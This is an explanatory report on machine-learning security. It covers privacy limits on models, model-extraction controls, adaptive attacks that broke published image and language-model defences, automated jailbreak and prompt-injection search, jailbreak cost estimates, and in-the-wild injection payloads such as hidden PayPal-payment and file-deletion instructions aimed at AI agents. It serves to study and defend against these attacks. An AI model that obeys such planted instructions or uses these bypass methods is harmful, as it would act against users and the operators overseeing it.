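Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a trained model. Let M be a training method that involves randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

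Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without the record. The number δ allows for a small chance that this does not hold.

This also limits membership inference. Let S be the set of models that would lead an attacker to guess "member" for a particular record. The inequality then limits the attacker's detection rate to at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the attacker can detect at most about 2.7% of members.

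The usual training method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total at every step. The noise hides individual records but also makes the model less accurate. Abadi, Chu and colleagues measured this on MNIST's handwritten digits in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), with δ at 0.00001. The last column below follows from the inequality:

| ε | Test accuracy | Most members an attacker can detect at a 1% false positive rate |
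|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.3% | No limit |
| 8 | 97% | No limit |
| 2 | 95% | 7.39% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1.65% |

At the strictest setting, the model made about six times as many errors as the unprotected model. At ε = 8 it lost little accuracy, but the guarantee at that level puts no useful limit on this attack. The noise may still help in practice.

Training with differential privacy lowers accuracy more on harder tasks. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no outside data, while RobustBench's undefended model reaches 94.78%. Fine-tuning a model already trained on public data can close much of that gap, but the privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning records.

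Small datasets also lose more accuracy. Suppose the insurer wants to publish the average of n numbers between 0 and 1. Changing one record can move the average by at most 1/n, so a standard method adds noise of typical size 1/(nε). With ε = 1, that is 0.01 for 100 records and 0.0001 for 10,000. A customer with several claims needs extra care, because an ε set to protect a single claim protects a customer with five claims less well.

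Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. This method reveals nothing about anyone's record, yet an attacker can recover the weights with a few queries.

### Controls that an ordinary API team can run

Rate limits and identity checks depend on each other. Suppose each account may send 1,000 queries a day. An attacker could still copy a logistic regression within seconds if it returns scores, or in three days if it returns only labels. Copying a small neural network needs 108,200 queries, which would take 109 days from one account or one day from 109 accounts.

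Large campaigns use many accounts in this way. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account, which a busy developer's coding agent might also send. The users in OpenAI's July campaign averaged about four extraction requests each over two days, so a limit low enough to stop them would also stop almost every customer.

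A team therefore has to make new accounts hard to get. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of abuse, and it bans those who don't. Restricting accounts is harder for a service open to anyone than for the insurer, which can limit access to repair shops it already pays. People who copy models also use stolen API keys, so customers need an easy way to cancel a key.

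Ordinary fraud monitoring can connect accounts that share a payment method or send requests at coordinated times. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. These signals can reveal a large campaign, but an attack that sends only 41 queries to a logistic regression would leave almost no pattern to find.

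Any API developer can also remove outputs that customers don't use, such as precise scores, and reject incomplete inputs, which made several of the attacks in the 2016 experiments easier. Language models can also leak their standing instructions, so passwords and customer records don't belong there. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Gong and Li, 2025) treats attacks on prompts as a separate category of extraction.

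Contract terms can forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs or reselling access. These terms give the company grounds to close an account and sue a customer it can identify, but they do little against someone who signs up with a false name and a stolen card. Whoever copies the model may also not be a customer. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors.

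### Controls that need specialists

Differentially private training needs someone who can choose ε, track how much privacy each training step uses and check how the noise affects accuracy. Using the content of queries to recognise extraction is also specialist work. Carlini and colleagues note that published detectors that do this are often vulnerable to attack themselves. Comparing queries across accounts means storing them centrally, which creates another privacy risk.

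The US agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers to make the data less useful to them. But an honest customer flagged by mistake also gets worse answers, without knowing why. Anthropic planned to do something similar with Claude Fable 5, quietly giving worse answers when a prompt seemed to be about developing frontier language models. After a backlash, described in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic decided within about a day to openly switch those users to a weaker model instead.

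Watermarks help an owner show that copying has happened, but don't prevent it. For example, the owner of a ten-class classifier could return a wrong label for one query in 1,000 and record these errors. A copier who sent 20,000 queries would collect about 20 of them. An unrelated model with an independent 10% chance of making each of the same errors would have about a one in 100 billion chance of making at least 15 of the 20.

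This only works if the copy memorises the errors. A large neural network might, but a logistic regression with three parameters can't memorise 20 isolated mistakes. Honest customers would also get one deliberately wrong answer in every 1,000, which the insurer could hardly justify when a wrong answer might delay someone's claim. If the model generates text, the owner can make it slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern, which a copy trained on that text may pick up. Paraphrasing the outputs or mixing them with other data can weaken the pattern, so the owner needs a specialist to test whether the watermark would survive.

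## Why do defences that test well fail against a determined attacker?

Developers usually test a defence by attacking it, so the result depends on the attacks as much as on the defence. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks and none works, the defence may be strong, or the tester may have missed one that would.

A real attacker can study a defence before choosing a method, so a defender needs to know the success rate of the best attack on that particular defence. The tester can't look that attack up and has to invent an adaptive attack, one designed against a single defence by someone who knows how it works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that this is harder for the developer than for the attacker, because the developer has to show that no attack can work, while the attacker needs only one that does.

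*APEX*, a recent paper on a defence for agents, ran into this problem when it tried an automated adaptive attack on AgentDojo. The attack did little better than the benchmark's original ones, so the paper left out the result and said that a proper test would need other attack strategies. A less careful team might have reported the attack's failure as evidence of robustness.

### Gradient masking

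Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient to find harmful changes to the image. In gradient masking, the gradient stops pointing towards those changes, although they still exist, so the attack stalls and the tester records a high accuracy.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one decimal place before classifying the image, so a pixel value of 0.43 becomes 0.4. If the attacker moves the pixel to 0.431, it still rounds to 0.4, so the gradient is zero and a simple gradient attack has no direction to follow. But an attacker with the usual limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise the pixel to 0.461, which rounds to 0.5. The classifier then receives a change of 0.1, about three times the attacker's change. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 63% of them are close enough to a rounding boundary for this to work. The attacker can find the right changes by ignoring the rounding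 step when computing the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues trace gradient masking to randomness, long chains of computation and steps with no useful gradient. RobustBench excludes many defences because of much the same features.

They also list warning signs, which a tester can look for without inventing a new attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
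- Random changes cause errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger size limit doesn't raise the success rate.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some images, although it could replace each image with a picture of something else.

### From 2017 to Sabre

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them with adaptive attacks. In an early case from 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they studied.

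The following year, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The developers of all nine had claimed robustness against white-box attackers, without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on gradient masking. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each developer had set for the attacker. Four of the seven show how far the results fell:

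| Defence | Images | Accuracy under attack, developers' tests | Accuracy under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the image from clean patches or remaining pixels | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resize and pad the image at random | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Redraw the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Encode pixels as on/off digits, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |

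The random resizing paper had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". The pixel encoding seems to have done harm, since adversarial training without it kept 47% accuracy under the same limit. The model with the encoding had been trained against a weak attack, so it never learned to resist a strong one. The two defences that did not rely on masking were forms of adversarial training, and neither did worse than its paper had reported.

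Testing then improved, as almost no developers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) still reported successful attacks on all thirteen defences it examined. These came from three leading conferences, and each was chosen to illustrate a different idea. Most were no more robust than a baseline model.

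Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences. Some developers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken someone else's, but hadn't adapted the attack to their own. Others had used attacks that maximised a number that could rise without the classifier making a mistake. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. But no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated.

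Researchers tend to attack defences they find suspicious, so these results don't prove that every published defence is weak. But Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences before knowing whether the attacks would work, and reported on all of them. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

Similar mistakes were still getting past reviewers in 2024, when a leading security conference accepted Sabre, a defence that filters an image before classifying it. Its developers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% for the previous best defence. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed out that some of the results were implausible. In a speech recognition test, accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under one. In another test, accuracy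 stayed near 93% even when the attacker could change every pixel by 0.5, enough to turn any picture solid grey.

The cause was a line of test code that replaced a useful gradient with a worse one. Carlini removed it, and the developers revised Sabre three times in response. Each time, changing a single line was enough to break it again:

| Version | What misled the attack | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack |
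|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An unnecessary substitute for the gradient | Remove it | 0% |
| First revision | A rounding step whose gradient pointed the wrong way | Use a better substitute | 0% |
| Second revision | Another rounding step | Ignore it during the search | 0% |
| Third revision | Unknown | Search in the opposite direction | 4% |

The developers replied that Sabre filters noisy inputs more strongly, which could make it more accurate under attack. They said of the grey pictures that an attack might not find such changes even if they exist. That may be true, in which case the 93% measured how weak the attack was. The developers had taken "adaptive attack" to mean the best of several existing attacks, and considered an attack designed against Sabre outside the scope of their paper. They did not confirm the result against the last version.

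### Twelve defences for language models

When attention turned to language models, many developers went back to testing with fixed collections of known attacks. In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight of the defences they studied, with success rates above 50% (*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*). That October, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection (*The Attacker Moves Second*). Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

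The defences belong to four families:

- Prompt wording: spotlighting, repeating the user's request, and RPO, which uses a search to find a protective prompt.
- Training on attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
- Filters: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Hidden checks that the attacker is not supposed to know about: Data Sentinel and MELON.

For each defence, the researchers picked the kind of attack they expected to work best. Most were automated searches, in which a language model proposed an attack, received feedback on the result and tried again. The table gives results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

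| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Adaptive search against GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
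| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

An attack counts as successful here if it reaches the attacker's goal in a given test scenario within 800 queries. Against the defended versions of Gemini, the median successful search needed between 14 and 46 queries.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested a defence with that model and attack would have measured an attack success rate of 0% and might have credited the defence. However, the adaptive search succeeded at least 47% of the time in every row.

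The remaining five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned model whose developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, which the adaptive search raised to 96%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, and in every case the researchers tried against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but the new attack bypassed it every time.

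Keeping MELON's design secret would have helped only a little. In one test with a Llama model, the search attack had a 76% success rate without any information about the defence and 95% with a description of how MELON works.

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote prompt injections for 40 challenges covering ten models and five defences, and every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. In 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search had attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively in 100%. The collective figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, which favours the humans in this comparison. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

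The success rate per submission was much lower. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. MELON made each attempt much less likely to work, but it didn't stop someone from eventually succeeding. These rates depend heavily on who took part, however. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it, probably more because of the participants than because of PromptGuard.

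Nasr and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The rates are not comparable across all twelve defences, because the tests used different benchmarks. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and tested whether each defence could be broken but did not measure how hard that was. Their search also received each filter's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

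The researchers left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Some of the researchers had helped build CaMeL, but the exclusion makes sense because those designs lose usefulness in ways this test would not have measured. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on prompt wording, training on known attacks or a filter alone, but it does not show that every design fails.

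### Why language models are harder to test

Part of the problem is the subject itself. Rando and colleagues argued earlier in 2025 that language models have made adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate, and they warned that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

Someone testing a jailbreak has to judge both whether the model's answer is harmful and whether the attack counts. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, for example, the answer contains nothing new. Even membership inference is harder to define, because a model may be able to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* after training on reviews and fan discussions but not on the book.

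These problems are harder to solve for language models because text is made of separate tokens. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can't do the same to a word. Automated searches for attacks are therefore less reliable on language models, and people often find better ones. This also limits defenders, because adversarial training needs a strong automated attack inside the training loop to work. Without one, most developers can train only on attacks that someone has already found.

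Tests often use a second language model, called a judge, to decide whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing useful. An attack that works on the model may also make the judge score the answer wrongly. The results are least reliable when a defence uses the same judge as its filter. The defence then blocks every answer the judge would label harmful, so it gets a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge misses. Outside researchers also struggle to repeat tests on commercial models, because companies update them without announcing it.

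Rando and colleagues consider four objections. One is that researchers are finally working on real security problems, after years of studying limits on pixel changes that no real attacker has to obey. Rando and colleagues agree that demonstrating a real weakness is valuable, but think scientific progress also needs narrow, precisely defined problems.

Some researchers expect jailbreaks to be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, because a language model never has to explain how to build a bomb, whereas an image classifier has to label some images "cat" and not others. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

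The other objections are that several imperfect layers of defence may make failures rare enough, and that newer models are already harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that both may be true of average attacks, but they doubt that the worst case has improved much and worry that complicated, secret defences prevent outsiders from checking.

Later results partly support these last two objections. Anthropic's tests of its newest classifiers suggest that a well-funded laboratory can make failures rare in a narrow subject. But Anthropic ran those tests on its own system, and outsiders can't easily check them. Rando and colleagues seem to have been too pessimistic about what layered defences can achieve, but right about how hard they are to evaluate.

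### Did NIST prove that guardrails must fail?

In June 2026, NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof comes from one of its senior scientists, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. It builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev uses a later version of this result, by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs:

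1. Choose a large number n. Among all the prompts that a policy blocks, look for one that no program of n bits or fewer can print. Such prompts exist, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts and only a finite number of short programs.
2. Suppose a checker could prove this property for some prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a proof, and print the prompt.
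3. That search program can be short. It has to contain the number n, but writing down n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is far below a million.
4. The short program would then print a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never find the proof.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow. The statement that the checker can't prove is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. The proof also considers only prompts that the policy blocks, so the prompt in question has not evaded it.

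A guardrail that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. The theorem applies to it, since there are still blocked prompts whose minimum program length nobody can prove, yet no attack can get past it. Such a guardrail would be useless, but to exclude it, any proof that guardrails must fail has to assume that they let useful requests through. Vassilev's proof makes no such assumption. A guardrail also doesn't need proof that a prompt is harmful, because it can block anything that it can't show to be safe.

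Vassilev extends the theorem to real models, which limit the length of a prompt. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a guardrail could in principle block a complete list of the harmful ones, but there are far too many prompts for anyone to check.

NIST recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the proof, because the history of broken defences is a better reason to follow it.

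### Can AI agents do the testing?

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. At the time, no AI system could read a paper about a defence and write an attack on it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do this yet. Each agent was given the description and code of a defence for image classifiers and asked to write a program that produces images that fool the defence.

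The benchmark has two sets of defences. For the real-world set, the researchers started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 varied defences with public code. They could not get most of that code to run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The other set has 24 implementations from a Google self-study course, whose writers recoded published defences to make them easy to analyse.

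The results differ between the first version of the paper, from March 2025, and the one that Carlini and colleagues presented at a conference that July:

| Version | Attacker | Course exercises broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| March | Best agent on real-world code | 54% | 21% |
| July | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| July | Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

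The July version added a newer model and combined several agents, and the figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed the same. Results on the exercises were a poor predictor of results on real-world defences. Opus 4 was only slightly better than Sonnet on the exercises, but broke more than twice as many real-world defences. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. This probably didn't matter much in the first version, because agents did little better even when the researchers gave them the attack paper.

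These models are now well over a year old, so current agents would probably break more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that autonomous AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Automated attackers also find weaknesses that a fixed test misses. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had frontier models attack one another in 21 scenarios. The success rate was between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first message counted. It rose to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker could adjust its approach over 15 rounds, even though the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

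An agent can therefore do a growing part of the specialist's work, and any working attack it finds is useful, whatever the method. But a failed automated attack is weak evidence of security, because a different agent or a person might succeed. Someone also has to check the apparent successes. Nasr and colleagues verified every attack by hand because their automated attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without breaking the defence.

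### What a sound evaluation contains

An evaluation should begin with a claim that other people can test. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy when an attacker with full white-box access can change each pixel by at most 0.031. "Robust to adversarial attacks" is too vague to disprove. They argue that a credible threat model should at least assume the attacker knows the model's architecture and how it was trained, and can query it. Publishing the code and the trained model lets others check the claim.

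The developer should then finish the defence before the final attack begins, and attack it again after any change. Each revision of Sabre needed a new test because the attack on the previous version was out of date. Testing the parts of a defence separately also helps. On handwritten digits, attacks succeeded 21% of the time against a revised Sabre that turned every pixel black or white. Earlier research had found that attacks succeeded only 13% of the time against that conversion alone, so the rest of Sabre seems to have weakened the defence.

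Several attacks test a defence better than one, provided the tester combines the results correctly. Suppose three attacks each fool a classifier on a different 20 out of 100 images. A tester who reports only the strongest attack will say that the classifier is 80% robust. But an attacker can try all three on every image, so the correct figure is 40%. A test of a language model should likewise count repeated tries, and it should include human attackers as well as automated ones. Nasr and colleagues suggest that developers try to break their own defence by hand, since they are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. They also suggest that developers make it easy for others to try.

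The evaluation also has to measure how useful the system remains. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested agents built on models trained to resist prompt injection. These agents ran out of time on 99% of tasks, compared with 13% for the undefended models. Some failed before they had read any outside content. An agent that can't complete a task may also be unable to carry out an attacker's instructions, so a low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent can resist attacks.

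Since most defences fail eventually, a tester should also estimate what a successful attack costs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four frontier models in July 2026. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject:

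| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

The cost gap between models is large enough to show that the choice of model matters, even if the exact costs are uncertain. The estimates are for an attacker who makes little effort, and FAR.AI found that an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. The $14,000 figure is an estimate for this toolkit, and someone with a new technique might spend much less.

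Researchers disagree about how much weight cost deserves. Vassilev wants to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds to compute instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Which position makes sense depends on the size of the cost. Ten seconds of computing deters nobody, while $14,000 would put off many casual attackers, though not a government. But once someone has found a universal jailbreak, others can use it too, and if 1,000 people do, the $14,000 works out at $14 each.

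The cost of an attack therefore means little until the defender compares it with what the attacker stands to gain. If a fraudster spends $300 finding a way past the insurer's classifier, a single false $1,000 claim more than covers the expense, and the same method may work on the next claim. The insurer can make the fraud less profitable by detecting successful attacks quickly and retraining the classifier, so that the fraudster has to pay for a new search each time.

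## How often are deployed models attacked?

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks on deployed models. Spammers try to get past filters every day, and people trying to copy commercial language models have sent them many millions of queries. But companies have reported few of the more sophisticated attacks that researchers study, and a company that suffers one may not notice. Figures from surveys that ask about attacks on AI range from under 4% to 77%, largely because the surveys count different things.

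### What 139 practitioners reported

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, questioned 139 people who work with machine learning. They recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities and kept the replies anonymous. About 65% of participants were machine learning engineers, machine learning researchers or data scientists. Only 28.7% of participants said they knew about adversarial machine learning.

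Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system at work. Their descriptions show that most of these incidents were something else, or too vague to classify:

| What they described | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other conventional attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing specific enough to classify | 9 |

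The five reported attacks on models, three evasion and two poisoning, make up 3.6% of the sample, and some are doubtful. Two of the evasion reports concerned autonomous vehicles that misread images, and the respondents weren't sure that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the third, job applicants spammed a recruitment system to find out what worked. One poisoning report was vague. In the other, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

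The true rate could also be higher. If all nine unclassifiable incidents were attacks on models, the share would be 10.1%. The sample included 35 academics with no industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack. The sample wasn't random, and even in a random sample of this size, five reports would be consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1.5% and 8%.

Some respondents may not have thought of routine evasion as an attack. One described users who tried different comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared the results. This is a simple black-box attack, but the respondent mentioned it in answer to a later question, so it isn't among the five.

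Respondents who knew about adversarial machine learning were more concerned about the attacks in the questionnaire, but having seen a circumvention did not predict concern about any particular attack. People who thought their systems were likely targets worried more about poisoning and evasion, and employees of security companies worried more about backdoors, evasion and membership inference. The researchers found no link between having seen a circumvention and a company's size, industry or experience with machine learning, though 24 cases are too few to rule one out.

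Respondents gave their most pressing security problems before they saw any particular attack in the questionnaire. They mentioned conventional security 35 times and attacks on models 21 times.

### How many models outsiders can reach

An attacker needs some access to a model or its data. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their systems. The table shows how many systems gave outsiders the access that each kind of attack requires:

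| Attack | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | 37.3% |
| Model extraction | 35.3% |
| Black-box evasion | 34.6% |
| Backdoor planted directly in the training data | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | 4.1% |

These shares are somewhat low because about a quarter of the respondents skipped at least one of the questions about access. They also measure only the opportunity to attack. Having access doesn't mean that an attack will work or that anyone will try it.

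About 16% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, and about the same share set no limit. Most research on black-box attacks assumes a limit between these extremes. But even 100 queries can be enough to copy a simple model.

Poisoning may also be easier than the table suggests. Among respondents who said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it first. Nearly half of all respondents fine-tuned models made by someone else. The survey took place in 2023 and left out people who only used tools like ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about today's language-model agents.

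### Do real attackers use these methods?

According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), security teams haven't made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority because attackers mostly use simple tactics. The researchers, who come from universities and industry, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

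They also studied a commercial phishing detector based on deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that attackers don't use more sophisticated ones, because the sample contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If an attacker had made a page that the detector confidently accepted, it would not have been among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove the claim in their title.

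Their main argument is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and that a commercial system is harder to attack than a model on its own. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change to a message affected the result.

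Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The team in third place used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the quicker method if queries are cheap.

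The same economic argument could justify more concern today, because attacks have become cheaper. AI agents can now do some of the specialist's work, and some leading models are cheap to jailbreak by FAR.AI's estimates. Attackers can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the most promising one and repeat.

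Attackers have less reason to use gradient attacks if they can't query the target. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that these attacks are impractical against systems that look for intruders in network traffic, because outsiders can't query them, and that blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, are a more realistic threat.

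In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) collected 32 AI security incidents and found that many occurred because companies had not followed ordinary good practice in security and privacy.

### Why the counts may be too low

A successful attack on a model can look like an ordinary error or ordinary use. The two respondents who reported errors in autonomous vehicles couldn't tell whether an attacker had caused them, and someone copying a small classifier may send fewer queries than a regular user. Many companies also do little to monitor their models for attacks.

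In the 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50 and varied widely, much as if people had been guessing, so the researchers couldn't use them. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) adds that nobody yet knows how to monitor AI systems to catch the most attacks with limited resources.

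*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise. That is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on how many attacks go unnoticed, which no survey has measured. A reported rate of 3.6% would mean a true rate of about 7% if companies noticed half of all attacks, and 36% if they noticed one in ten.

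Attacks that copy a model or identify a patient in its training data are probably the most undercounted, because the attacker takes nothing that the owner would miss. A fraudster who evades a classifier, by contrast, causes a loss that may eventually show up in the accounts.

### Cases of poisoning and evasion

VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share their findings. Researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in one family of ransomware. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that someone had used a tool to make many variants of one file. Several companies began classifying the variants as ransomware, although most wouldn't run, according to *added VirusTotal case-study*, an early version of the incident's entry in a catalogue kept by the US nonprofit MITRE. The known damage was misleading examples in data that companies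 use to train and update their detectors. Neither record gives a financial loss or a motive.

A face recognition fraud in China involved far more money. From 2018, two people used photographs of other people's faces to pass the identity check on a local government's tax system. They turned the photographs into video and sent it to the system in place of the phone's camera feed. They set up a shell company and issued fake invoices worth about $77 million. The attack did not need carefully calculated changes to the pixels, so it fits the argument that attackers prefer simple methods.

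### Prompt injection in 2026

Most published cases of prompt injection are demonstrations by researchers. In August, *Grok chat history leak* (Adversa AI, 2026) described an attack that made the chatbot Grok leak users' full chat histories without the users clicking anything. Adversa AI sells AI security testing, and this appears to have been a demonstration. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to the AI agent Manus and got it to run code before it warned the user. Salt Labs used a harmless test command, and the flaw has since been fixed. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days.

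These cases show that widely used agents can fail, but not how often criminals exploit them. Scans of the web are better evidence of attempts. In April 2026, the security company Forcepoint described ten prompt injections it had found on live web pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, one gave complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another tried to make coding assistants delete files. A milder one told the AI to credit a particular consultant and recommend his services. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another company, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments.

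Google searched a much larger archive, which collects two to three billion pages each month. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google also found pranks and harmless requests, such as an instruction to write like a bird. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

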